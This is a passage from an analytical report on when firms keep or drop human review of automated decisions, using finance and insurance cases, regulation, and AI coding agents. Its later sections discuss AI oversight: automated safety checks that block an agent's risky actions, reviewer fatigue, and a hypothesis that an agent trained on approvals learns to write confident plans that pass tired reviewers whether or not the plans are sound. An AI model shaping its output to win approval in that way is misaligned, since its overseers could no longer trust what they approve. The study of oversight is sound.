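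Random checks are a form of voluntary human review that has survived. In Gen Re's survey, 59% of insurers used random holdouts, and 41% checked doctors' statements after approving policies. Each kind of check covered only about a tenth of cases. A post-issue audit doesn't keep the customer waiting, so *d*, the profit that the invented lender lost to delay, is close to zero. The audit also reveals mistakes that could otherwise stay hidden for decades, whereas a car lender finds out within a few years whether its model works. The insurer can use what it learns to correct its rules for later applicants, and it may be able to cancel the policy of a customer who lied.

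### How far the law steers each line

American car insurers must publish their pricing rules in almost every state, and many states must approve a change before it takes effect. An underwriter who thinks a driver deserves 10% off usually can't just charge less, because the insurer must follow the rules it filed. The law therefore favored formulas over case-by-case judgment even before computers arrived. Competition better explains why the formulas became so detailed than why insurers used them at all.

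Regulators also limit what goes into the formula. Fifteen states explicitly ban price optimization, or setting prices by something other than risk, such as how likely a customer is to leave. California doesn't let car insurers use credit records, and its insurance commissioner has proposed banning marital status too, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). The state has since added an optional review for insurers before they formally apply for a price change, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026).

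Home insurers face similar price controls, which held back automation in California. Until the end of 2024, the state made insurers base the wildfire part of their prices on past losses. It now lets them use catastrophe models.

State regulators check the terms of life insurance policies but generally leave prices to the insurer. Of the three kinds of insurance, life is thus the one where the law is closest to neutral, and underwriters have kept the largest role there. Competition led life insurers to drop blood tests much faster than it led them to drop underwriters.

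Newer rules cover AI in all three lines of insurance. In a model bulletin for states to adopt, NAIC (2023) told insurers to keep a written program for managing their AI systems and encouraged them to test for errors and bias. The bulletin doesn't require a person to review decisions, but it lists the extent of human involvement as one factor in how strict an insurer's controls should be, so an insurer that removes people may need stricter controls. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and four other states had their own rules or guidance, according to NAIC (2026). Connecticut adopted it in 2024 and now proposes to require continuing tests of AI in underwriting and claims, and a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, 2026).

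Colorado goes further on discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, car and health insurers that use outside data, such as credit scores or driving records, to test whether their models discriminate unfairly by race and to fix any that do. In September 2025, the state was still deciding how insurers should run the tests, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025).

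The same regulation requires a person to be responsible for individual decisions only in health insurance. If a model helps an insurer refuse or change a request for treatment, a doctor or other health care provider must be ultimately responsible for the decision. A Colorado car or life insurer can comply without anyone reading an application.

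## Where people still decide, by choice or by legal requirement

Life insurers have kept underwriters on most applications, although almost nothing in the law requires it. People also still make many of the decisions in some very large markets for insurance, business loans and bonds. If competition always removed human review that no law protects, such cases should be rare and small.

### Lead underwriters at Lloyd's

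Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where insurers, organized into syndicates, share risks too large or unusual for one company, such as an oil platform or a nuclear plant. A broker takes the risk to a lead underwriter, who sets the price and terms. Other underwriters, called followers, then take smaller shares. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* (2026) cites a broker who explained in 1810 that underwriters would follow a colleague whose judgment they trusted. Followers were therefore relying on someone else's opinion long before software could follow a lead more cheaply.

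About 7% of Lloyd's premiums in 2023 came from enhanced underwriting, according to Insurance Times, and there has been no newer count. The association's *The Growth of Enhanced Underwriting in the Lloyd's Market* (2025) defines the term to include underwriters who only take advice from software, as well as syndicates whose software decides alone, so the 7% overstates automation. Ki, a syndicate whose software decides alone, managed $1.11 billion of premiums in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026), roughly 1.4% of the £59.8 billion that Lloyd's (2025) forecast for the whole market that year.

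Automation is mostly happening among followers. Teams that follow whole portfolios, instead of choosing risks one by one, expect to write £5.1 billion in 2026, or 7.6% of the market's planned premiums. Matt Yeldham, chief underwriting officer of the insurer Aegis London, suggested in 2025 that automated following could eventually cover up to 60% of business at Lloyd's. That is close to the 57% of premiums that insurers, on average, say they don't lead.

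Review has to save more in mistakes (*pL*) than it costs in staff and delay. This condition, from the example of the invented lender, explains why leaders keep their underwriters and followers may not. For example, a careful analysis of a factory might cost $3,000 and have a 1% chance of preventing a mistake that would cost its insurers $5 million in total.

| Insurer | Share of the risk | Its loss from the mistake (*L*) | Expected saving (*pL*) | Gain from its own analysis |
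|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 20% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | +$7,000 |
| Follower | 2% | $100,000 | $1,000 | −$2,000 |

The analysis takes as long for a small share as for a large one. The follower's real saving would probably be even lower, because the leader has already corrected the more obvious mistakes.

Clients also want a person for some of the work lead underwriters do. They look for someone who already understands their business and can devise cover for an unusual problem, and some will choose a strong lead underwriter whose price isn't the lowest. In fields such as nuclear power, where there have been few claims to learn from, a named underwriter's reputation still matters a lot.

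This protects fewer people than the 43% suggests. The Lloyd's Market Association thinks many nominal lead insurers have little influence over the terms and mainly supply money. In its survey, 65% of respondents expected the number of lead underwriters to shrink within five to ten years. Followers who repeat the leader's work at nearly the leader's cost are in the weakest position, and some brokers expect they will have to offer a discount.

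Everyone interviewed for the association's study nevertheless rejected "blind follow", in which a follower leaves assessing the risk entirely to the leader. Regulators expect followers to understand what they are insuring, so this caution is only partly voluntary.

CFC, a specialty insurer in London, offers a clearer example of voluntary review. In April 2026 it began testing an AI system that reads emailed applications for simple cyber insurance and prepares a quote in seconds. An underwriter approves every quote before CFC sends it (Araullo, 2026, *CFC pilots agentic AI system that underwrites in seconds*). But most firms would keep a reviewer during a trial. The harder test will be whether CFC still requires approval if its underwriters go a year with almost nothing to correct.

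### Bank loans to small firms

A bank can get a salaried borrower's record from a credit bureau, but a small firm's prospects may depend on whether its owner is competent or its main customer is about to leave. Bankers call this soft information because it is hard to record as numbers. Relationship lending means gathering it through meetings and repeated dealings.

The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) covered about 1,300 US banks in 2022. Excluding credit cards, only one bank in ten had a scoring system that could even partly automate underwriting for some small-business loans. Fewer than one in thirty let a system approve loans by itself, and fewer than one in a hundred did so for a loan of $250,000.

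These figures are shares of banks rather than of loans, so they understate how common automation is. Large banks make many loans each, and a substantial minority of them approve some small loans automatically. The people who decide on loans meet the applicants at nine in ten small banks, but at only four in ten large ones.

Suppose a meeting and the preparation for it cost a bank $300 and reduce the chance of making a bad loan by one percentage point. If the bank loses half the money on a bad loan, the meeting saves an average of $2,500 on a loan of $500,000 but only $100 on a loan of $20,000. The break-even point is a loan of $60,000. These figures are invented, but they fit the survey's finding that banks automate smaller loans almost exclusively. They also fit the trade-credit experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which people's adjustments reduced risk only for private firms with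 little public information.

These lenders lose less from delay than a mortgage lender would in a refinancing boom. For most banks, the only frequent competitors are other banks with branches nearby, and customers outside a bank's area tend to prefer a closer bank. Three quarters of banks can also approve a simple small loan within five business days.

Small banks, which rely most on personal knowledge, are becoming fewer. According to the FDIC, their number in the United States fell by almost 46% between 2008 and 2023, but with only 15% of the industry's assets they still held nearly 42% of small loans to businesses. Mergers and regulation may explain much of the fall, so it doesn't show that small banks' underwriting was uncompetitive. Competition from online lenders seems to have grown since 2016, though, and banks admit that these rivals are faster and more convenient. The survey predates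 current language models, which can read a firm's accounts and correspondence and may turn some soft information into data.

### Large and illiquid bond trades

A company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds. Some bonds go weeks without a trade, so a dealer who is asked for a price may have no recent price to copy. The table shows how much of the trading in several American markets is electronic.

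| Market | Electronic share | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 55% in 2025 | Down 4 points in a year |
| Safer company bonds (investment grade) | 48% | Investors expect about 3 points more in two to three years |
| Riskier company bonds (high yield) | 32% | Investors expect about 3 points more in two to three years |
| State and local government bonds | 18.7% in 2025 | Up 0.6 points in a year |
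| Investment-grade trades of $5 million or more | About 35% at the end of 2025 | Up from 7% slightly less than a decade earlier |

The figures for government bonds come from The DESK's *US Treasury e-trading declined in 2025*, those for company bonds from Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), and those for state and local bonds from Bond Case Briefs' *US Muni Market Expands, Automation Trails* (2026). The last row is from Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026).

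People probably decide more trades than the table implies, because a person may still decide a trade made electronically. For example, an investor may request prices from several dealers on a screen, and a person may answer. People almost certainly handle most of the trades that aren't electronic, which make up about four fifths of the market in state and local bonds.

Large trades give an investor reason to pay for a person's discretion. If five dealers learn that someone wants to sell $10 million of a rarely traded bond, they may lower their prices before the sale. A fall of 0.25% would cost the seller $25,000, far more than paying a trader to spend a morning finding one discreet buyer. On a $20,000 trade, the same fall would cost $50. But trade size can't explain why people still handle state and local bonds, where the average customer trade is only $289,000. The bigger obstacle to automation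 in that market is probably the huge number of different bonds.

The large size of a trade protects human traders less than it used to, as the last row shows. Part of the change comes from portfolio trading, in which a dealer quotes one price for a whole basket of bonds. Baskets that used to take a day or more to trade can now trade in half an hour. Investment firms are still adding a few traders, because corporate bond volume rose by 22% in 2025. But a trader who handles more bonds in a day has less time to think about each one, so the judgment that goes into each trade can decline even if firms cut no jobs.

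People handled a larger share of government bond trading in 2025 because investors made more package trades, which combine bonds with other contracts and often need negotiation. Electronic trading grew by 8% in dollar value, but voice trading grew faster. Complexity also helped Chicago's options pits outlast the futures pits, and it is one reason New York's designated market makers can still run an unusual closing auction by hand.

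### A right to ask for a person

People who apply for consumer loans rarely bring in enough profit to justify this kind of attention, but European law gives them some protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

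If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Reviewing decisions only on request costs much less than having a person check every one. If a review costs $25 and 2% of applicants ask for one, the average cost is 50 cents an application. The right is of little use to people who don't know about it or can't tell that the decision was wrong.

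Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a firm can't avoid the article by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but would not disclose how it weighted the factors. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could point to an employee who had read the score and signed the refusal.

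The ruling makes a human signature at the end of the process a weaker defense, but it doesn't require a person to review every loan. The exceptions in Article 22 still apply, and the court left it to a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid one.

### The EU AI Act's overseers

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The list reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes software that judges individuals' creditworthiness and software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It makes an exception for fraud detection and doesn't mention car or home insurance.

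Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, overrule that output and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require this for credit or insurance. A bank could therefore let software decide thousands of applications while a small team watched for problems, as long as the team could intervene.

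These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for credit and insurance to December 2, 2027, mainly because technical standards were late. The same law covers systems already in use on that date only if their designs later change significantly. A lender that introduces a model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside the rules for years, though most lenders rebuild their models eventually.

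### Machines that check machines

American regulators required automated checks on share orders rather than trying to put a person back into each trade. The SEC proposed its Market Access Rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November, six months after the flash crash. Under the rule, a broker's computers must check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that would exceed preset financial limits or that look like errors in price or size. People set the limits, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

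Knight Capital's loss in 2012 led to the SEC's first case under the market access rule, which Knight settled for $12 million. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that year, which the SEC found defective because it didn't state that the controls complied with the rule. Software that enforced the limit could have stopped the trading within seconds. The certificate didn't prevent the trading, and the staff took longer to stop it.

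### Judgment or a signature

A law can require a review more easily than it can require the reviewer to be attentive. A firm that would rather not have reviewers will look for the cheapest review that satisfies the law, and will pay for a more thorough one only if that prevents losses the firm itself would bear.

American health insurance is an extreme case. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, and at $150 an hour each review would have cost 5 cents. Cigna disputed the report and said its system was meant to speed up payment for routine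 claims.

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. They defer to bad recommendations and sometimes override good ones. The policies may also do harm, by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use and by shifting blame for its errors to the official who was supposed to catch them. Green studied government, but a bank's reviewers face the same difficulty and are also under pressure from competitors.

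Researchers often measure human review by how often people change the result. Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could correct the sorting but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. They were short of time, and some worried about having to justify a change to their superiors.

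As with GENIUS, a low rate doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. How they respond to the software's errors is more informative. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied this at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about the families, which a reviewer who sees only the software's output would lack.

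Better software can make inattention worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people trust accurate systems and are less likely to notice when a system they trust fails. The AI Act's remedy, that overseers should remain aware of this tendency, is weak. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, told the IAPP in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea.

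Regulators could test whether reviewers pay attention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may miss useless oversight, with experiments, which are more reliable but expensive. In one such experiment, a regulator could slip 100 known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work. If they caught 40, they would match the rate of the invented lender's underwriter, who caught 12 mistakes out of 30. If they caught none, the firm would be paying them only to sign off on decisions.

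### Putting the same cost on every rival

The two invented lenders at first earned more when both used underwriters than when neither did, but each could gain by dropping its own. A well-enforced rule requiring human review at both would remove that temptation, which neither lender could do alone.

The same rule would remain in force as the software improved. It could protect borrowers even after review was no longer profitable for lenders. But once reviewers added as many errors as they removed, lenders would spend $30 an application with no net reduction in errors, and they would probably pass that cost on to borrowers.

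The rule also has to apply to every competitor that matters, as the market-wide trading pauses did after the flash crash. The EU's data protection law can apply even to a foreign lender if it offers loans to people in the EU.

The human review that survives by choice is mostly in business between firms, where the laws requiring review generally don't apply. Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's credit and insurance rules protect individuals, so they generally don't cover a loan to a company, a share of an oil platform's insurance or a $10 million bond trade. If software becomes good enough at those decisions, firms will be largely free to stop paying people to make them.

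## What finance does and does not predict about human review of AI

Stock exchanges and mortgage lenders handed most routine decisions to software, while small-business lenders and lead underwriters at Lloyd's kept theirs. Six conditions help explain the difference, and readers can use them to test how far the financial cases apply to other uses of AI.

Measurable results, quick feedback and many similar decisions help managers find out whether a person adds anything. The car lender in *Rise of the Machines* had all three, and its managers gave more of the work to software. A life insurer may wait decades to learn that it misjudged an applicant, and underwriters still see most life insurance applications.

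When customers can switch easily, a firm with even a small disadvantage soon loses business. Brokers could send their next order to a faster exchange, whereas savers took about half a century to move most of their money into index funds.

The remaining conditions are that a mistake costs little and that the firm itself pays for it. A $10 million bond trade can justify a morning of a trader's time in a way that a $20,000 trade can't. If a firm that pays for its own mistakes drops its reviewers, the software is probably good enough. A firm that can pass the loss to someone else may drop them too early, as some mortgage lenders did with income checks before 2008.

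### Software agents, diagnosis and hiring

An AI agent takes actions, such as running a program or sending a message, instead of only answering questions. The table shows how the six conditions apply to agents that write and run software, to medical diagnosis, and to choosing among job applicants.

| Condition | Software agents | Medical diagnosis | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Mostly, by testing the program | Partly, if later tests settle the question | Poorly |
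| Quick feedback | Often within minutes | Days to years | Months to years |
| Many similar decisions | Yes, for single actions | Yes, for routine scans | Yes, for first screening |
| Customers switch easily | Yes | Rarely | Partly, since applicants take other offers |
| Firm bears the loss | Mostly | Partly, through lawsuits | Only for bad hires |
| Small cost per error | Usually, with rare disasters | No | For the employer, at first screening |
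| Do the financial cases predict loss of voluntary review? | Yes, for approval of single actions | Only for routine second opinions | Yes for first screening, no for the final choice |

The comparison with finance fits software agents best. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. The comparison fits less well where a rare failure would be terrible. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for about one failure per 100 million hours. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, a car maker would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. That would take 82 years with 10,000 cars each driving an hour a day, so the car maker can't learn from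 road trials alone whether it still needs people to review the code.

A wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, so the financial cases give little reason to expect hospitals to drop doctors, even where the law would allow it. But a hospital that chooses to have a second radiologist read every scan may well replace that radiologist with software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which a supposed AI gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience only partly protected them. A radiologist who sees the software's answer first may therefore catch few of its errors.

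In hiring, an employer learns how its recruits perform but not how the people it rejected would have done. If two applicants are about equally good, the employer loses almost nothing by rejecting the better one, though that applicant may miss out on a job. Employers therefore have little reason to pay for careful human review of the first screening. The same paper cites a study in which recruiters with better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. Employers have more reason to pay for careful review of the final choice, because they make it less often and a bad hire is expensive.

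### Whether a reviewer improves on the machine

Review can be worthwhile only if *p* is positive, meaning that the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The table gives this second difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

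| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

One research team used the same setup for several tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time on two of them. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 percentage points worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. If so, human reviewers could start making results worse once the software becomes better at the task than they are.

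The experiments resemble human review fairly closely, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who lowers it slightly may still be worth paying if they catch a rare mistake that would ruin the firm.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and summarize experiments on generative AI, and covered 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone.

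Teams of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this. The pattern fits Cao and colleagues' study, in which stock analysts improved an AI's forecasts by supplying their own. A firm may get more from its staff by giving them separate work than by having them check everything the AI does.

Reviewers may also get worse at the job the longer they do it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" through fatigue and lost skills. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare failures that still need a person.

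They also describe how tired reviewers could affect the AI itself. If a developer trains an agent on which of its plans people approve, and tired people approve plans that look confident and are easy to skim, the agent learns to write such plans whether or not they are sound. This is a hypothesis, and their paper cites other people's experiments but reports no new ones. To keep reviewers alert, they suggest that people record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, and that nobody review work they would benefit from approving.

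### Firms that drop approval and firms that keep it

The clearest recent case of firms dropping human approval is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users for approval by default before acting. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of the requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they seem to have reviewed plans much more carefully.

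Anthropic compared people with the automated check by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Testers | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 89.0% |
| Either one | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's figures, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' account of fatigue.

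Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose, so people may do better in real use. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. But users could choose between the two, and those doing riskier work may have kept manual approval.

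Business customers who adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more changes to their programs. Even if the check caused only part of that increase, a firm that insists on approving each action could fall behind its competitors.

Some review has moved to a later stage. Engineers at Adobe review finished changes, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's February study, covering late 2025 and early 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns.

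Most developers kept people closely involved in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or on trial, many of them in finance. 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Two thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, so *d*, the profit a firm loses to delay, is probably small for them. A market maker, by contrast, can lose money in less than a thousandth of a second.

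British financial firms are still cautious. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which 105 firms completed in full.

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents in use | 80% |
| Agents that act within preset rules | 46% |
| Agents that need a person's approval for some actions | 22% |
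| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year. But twice as many firms had agents that act within preset rules as had agents that need approval, so the rarity of broad autonomy doesn't mean that people approve most actions. The 2% is also weak evidence about the trend. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* gives the same figure for the regulators' previous survey, but that was a share of AI uses, not of firms.

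JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Large trading firms have long let conventional programs trade without a person approving each order, so their caution is specific to this new kind of software. It may also be partly due to regulators, who hold the firms responsible for what their systems do.

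### Why AI could displace reviewers faster than earlier software did

Mortgage underwriters could move from ordinary files to unusual ones because the software couldn't phone an employer or question an odd payslip. Current AI systems can read documents, write to customers and compare accounts, so they may take over several parts of a job at once, along with the work that displaced staff would have moved to.

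As AI takes over the exceptions too, each remaining human review becomes more expensive. Suppose a lender spends $2,000 a week on training and supervising its underwriters, regardless of how many files they review. If they review 200 difficult files a week, that comes to $10 a file. If AI takes over 180 of those files, it comes to $100 for each of the remaining 20, on top of the cost of reviewing them.

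The automated check in Anthropic's Claude Code also keeps exceptions away from people. Countrywide's CLUES sent every loan it didn't approve to an underwriter, but when Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

A supplier can also change AI supervision at many firms at the same time. American lenders took about five years to adopt automated underwriting for most of the loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several of its plans within a week of announcing the change, although companies can restore the old default for all their staff.

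People may also be unable to keep up with the amount of work. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (CCAF, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey of 628 firms, suppliers and regulators, warns that AI now writes too much code too quickly for traditional manual review to work well. New York's specialists faced a similar problem as trading volume grew.

### What could slow the change

Hospitals and law firms can't replace a licensed professional as freely as a lender can replace an underwriter. But licensing may keep a doctor's name on a decision without making the doctor study it, as the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna suggest. Liability gives firms a stronger reason to review carefully only if they expect to pay. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators wanted the regulated financial firm to bear primary responsibility for AI, compared with 18% of industry respondents.

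Some buyers will pay to have a person do the work, as clients do for lead underwriters at Lloyd's. This preference should matter most when a buyer makes a few large purchases and can meet the person. It offers less protection to a reviewer who approves thousands of an AI agent's actions and whom the buyer never sees.

One firm's failure can also bring stricter rules or lost trust for its whole industry. Firms share an interest in preventing such a failure, but a firm that drops review keeps all the savings and bears only part of the damage. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that autonomous AI could amplify market swings when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Having people approve trades one at a time might not prevent this, because each trade can look sensible to the person who approves it. Market-wide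 limits, like the trading pauses that followed the flash crash, address the risk more directly.

### What would make review worth paying for

The invented lender from the earlier example uses software that makes 15 mistakes per 1,000 applications. Review saves it $16 an application and costs $30 if its rivals also take a day, or $45 if a rival answers at once. The table shows how much the lender would gain or lose by reviewing under different arrangements.

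| Arrangement | If all rivals take a day | If a rival answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −$14 | −$29 |
| The lender also pays for the borrower's $6,000 loss | +$10 | −$5 |
| Insurance covers the lender's losses at a fixed premium | −$30 | −$45 |
| Investors who buy its loans pay $20 more an application for review | +$6 | −$9 |

Liability makes mistakes more expensive, but firms will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. If an automated check catches far more mistakes than a person does, a firm that fears lawsuits will buy the check. Liability laws can also encourage token human review. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a liability law that the European Union proposed and later withdrew. The law would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, giving firms a reason to claim that someone was involved.

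Insurance can weaken the case for review. If the premium is the same with or without review, the lender saves nothing by preventing mistakes, because the insurer pays for them. But an insurer could charge less to lenders with effective review, or make it a condition of cover. It would see claims from many firms, so it might learn sooner than any one of them whether reviewers were helping. If they weren't, it would presumably ask for something else.

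Buyers can make human review profitable by paying for it, but they need to know that it is done. In the British survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A buyer could ask for evidence, such as how many planted errors the supplier's reviewers caught.

An industry standard instead gets every rival to accept the same delay. If all lenders followed one, reviewing would cost the lender in the example $14 an application instead of $29. But each lender would still gain at least $14 an application by breaking the standard, so the standard would need to be combined with penalties or another remedy. If the lender were also liable for borrowers' losses, it would earn $10 an application by reviewing.

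A standard that only requires a committee or a written policy may achieve little. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that ethical oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft kept its formal structure but lost influence as competition grew. The study relies on public documents and reports, so it can't establish that competition was the cause.

A law can require review even when review loses money, but it may not reach rivals abroad. A foreign lender could use the same software, skip review, and owe borrowers nothing for its mistakes. The table leaves out the cost of delay.

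| Lender | Mistakes | Underwriter | Total per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with no review or liability | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Domestic, with required review | $44 | $25 | $69 |
| Domestic, with required review and liability | $110 | $25 | $135 |

Liability gives the domestic lender its best reason to prevent mistakes, but escaping that liability is the foreign lender's biggest advantage. A country can remove this advantage by applying the same rules to everyone who serves its residents, if its courts can enforce them. Enforcement is easier against a hospital, which treats patients locally, than against a software supplier that could be anywhere.

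Governments may also hesitate to slow their own firms down. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* presents AI as a way to raise productivity in finance, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to gain influence over policy. Borders limit a large buyer less than a government, because the buyer can put the same review requirement in every supplier's contract, wherever the supplier is based.
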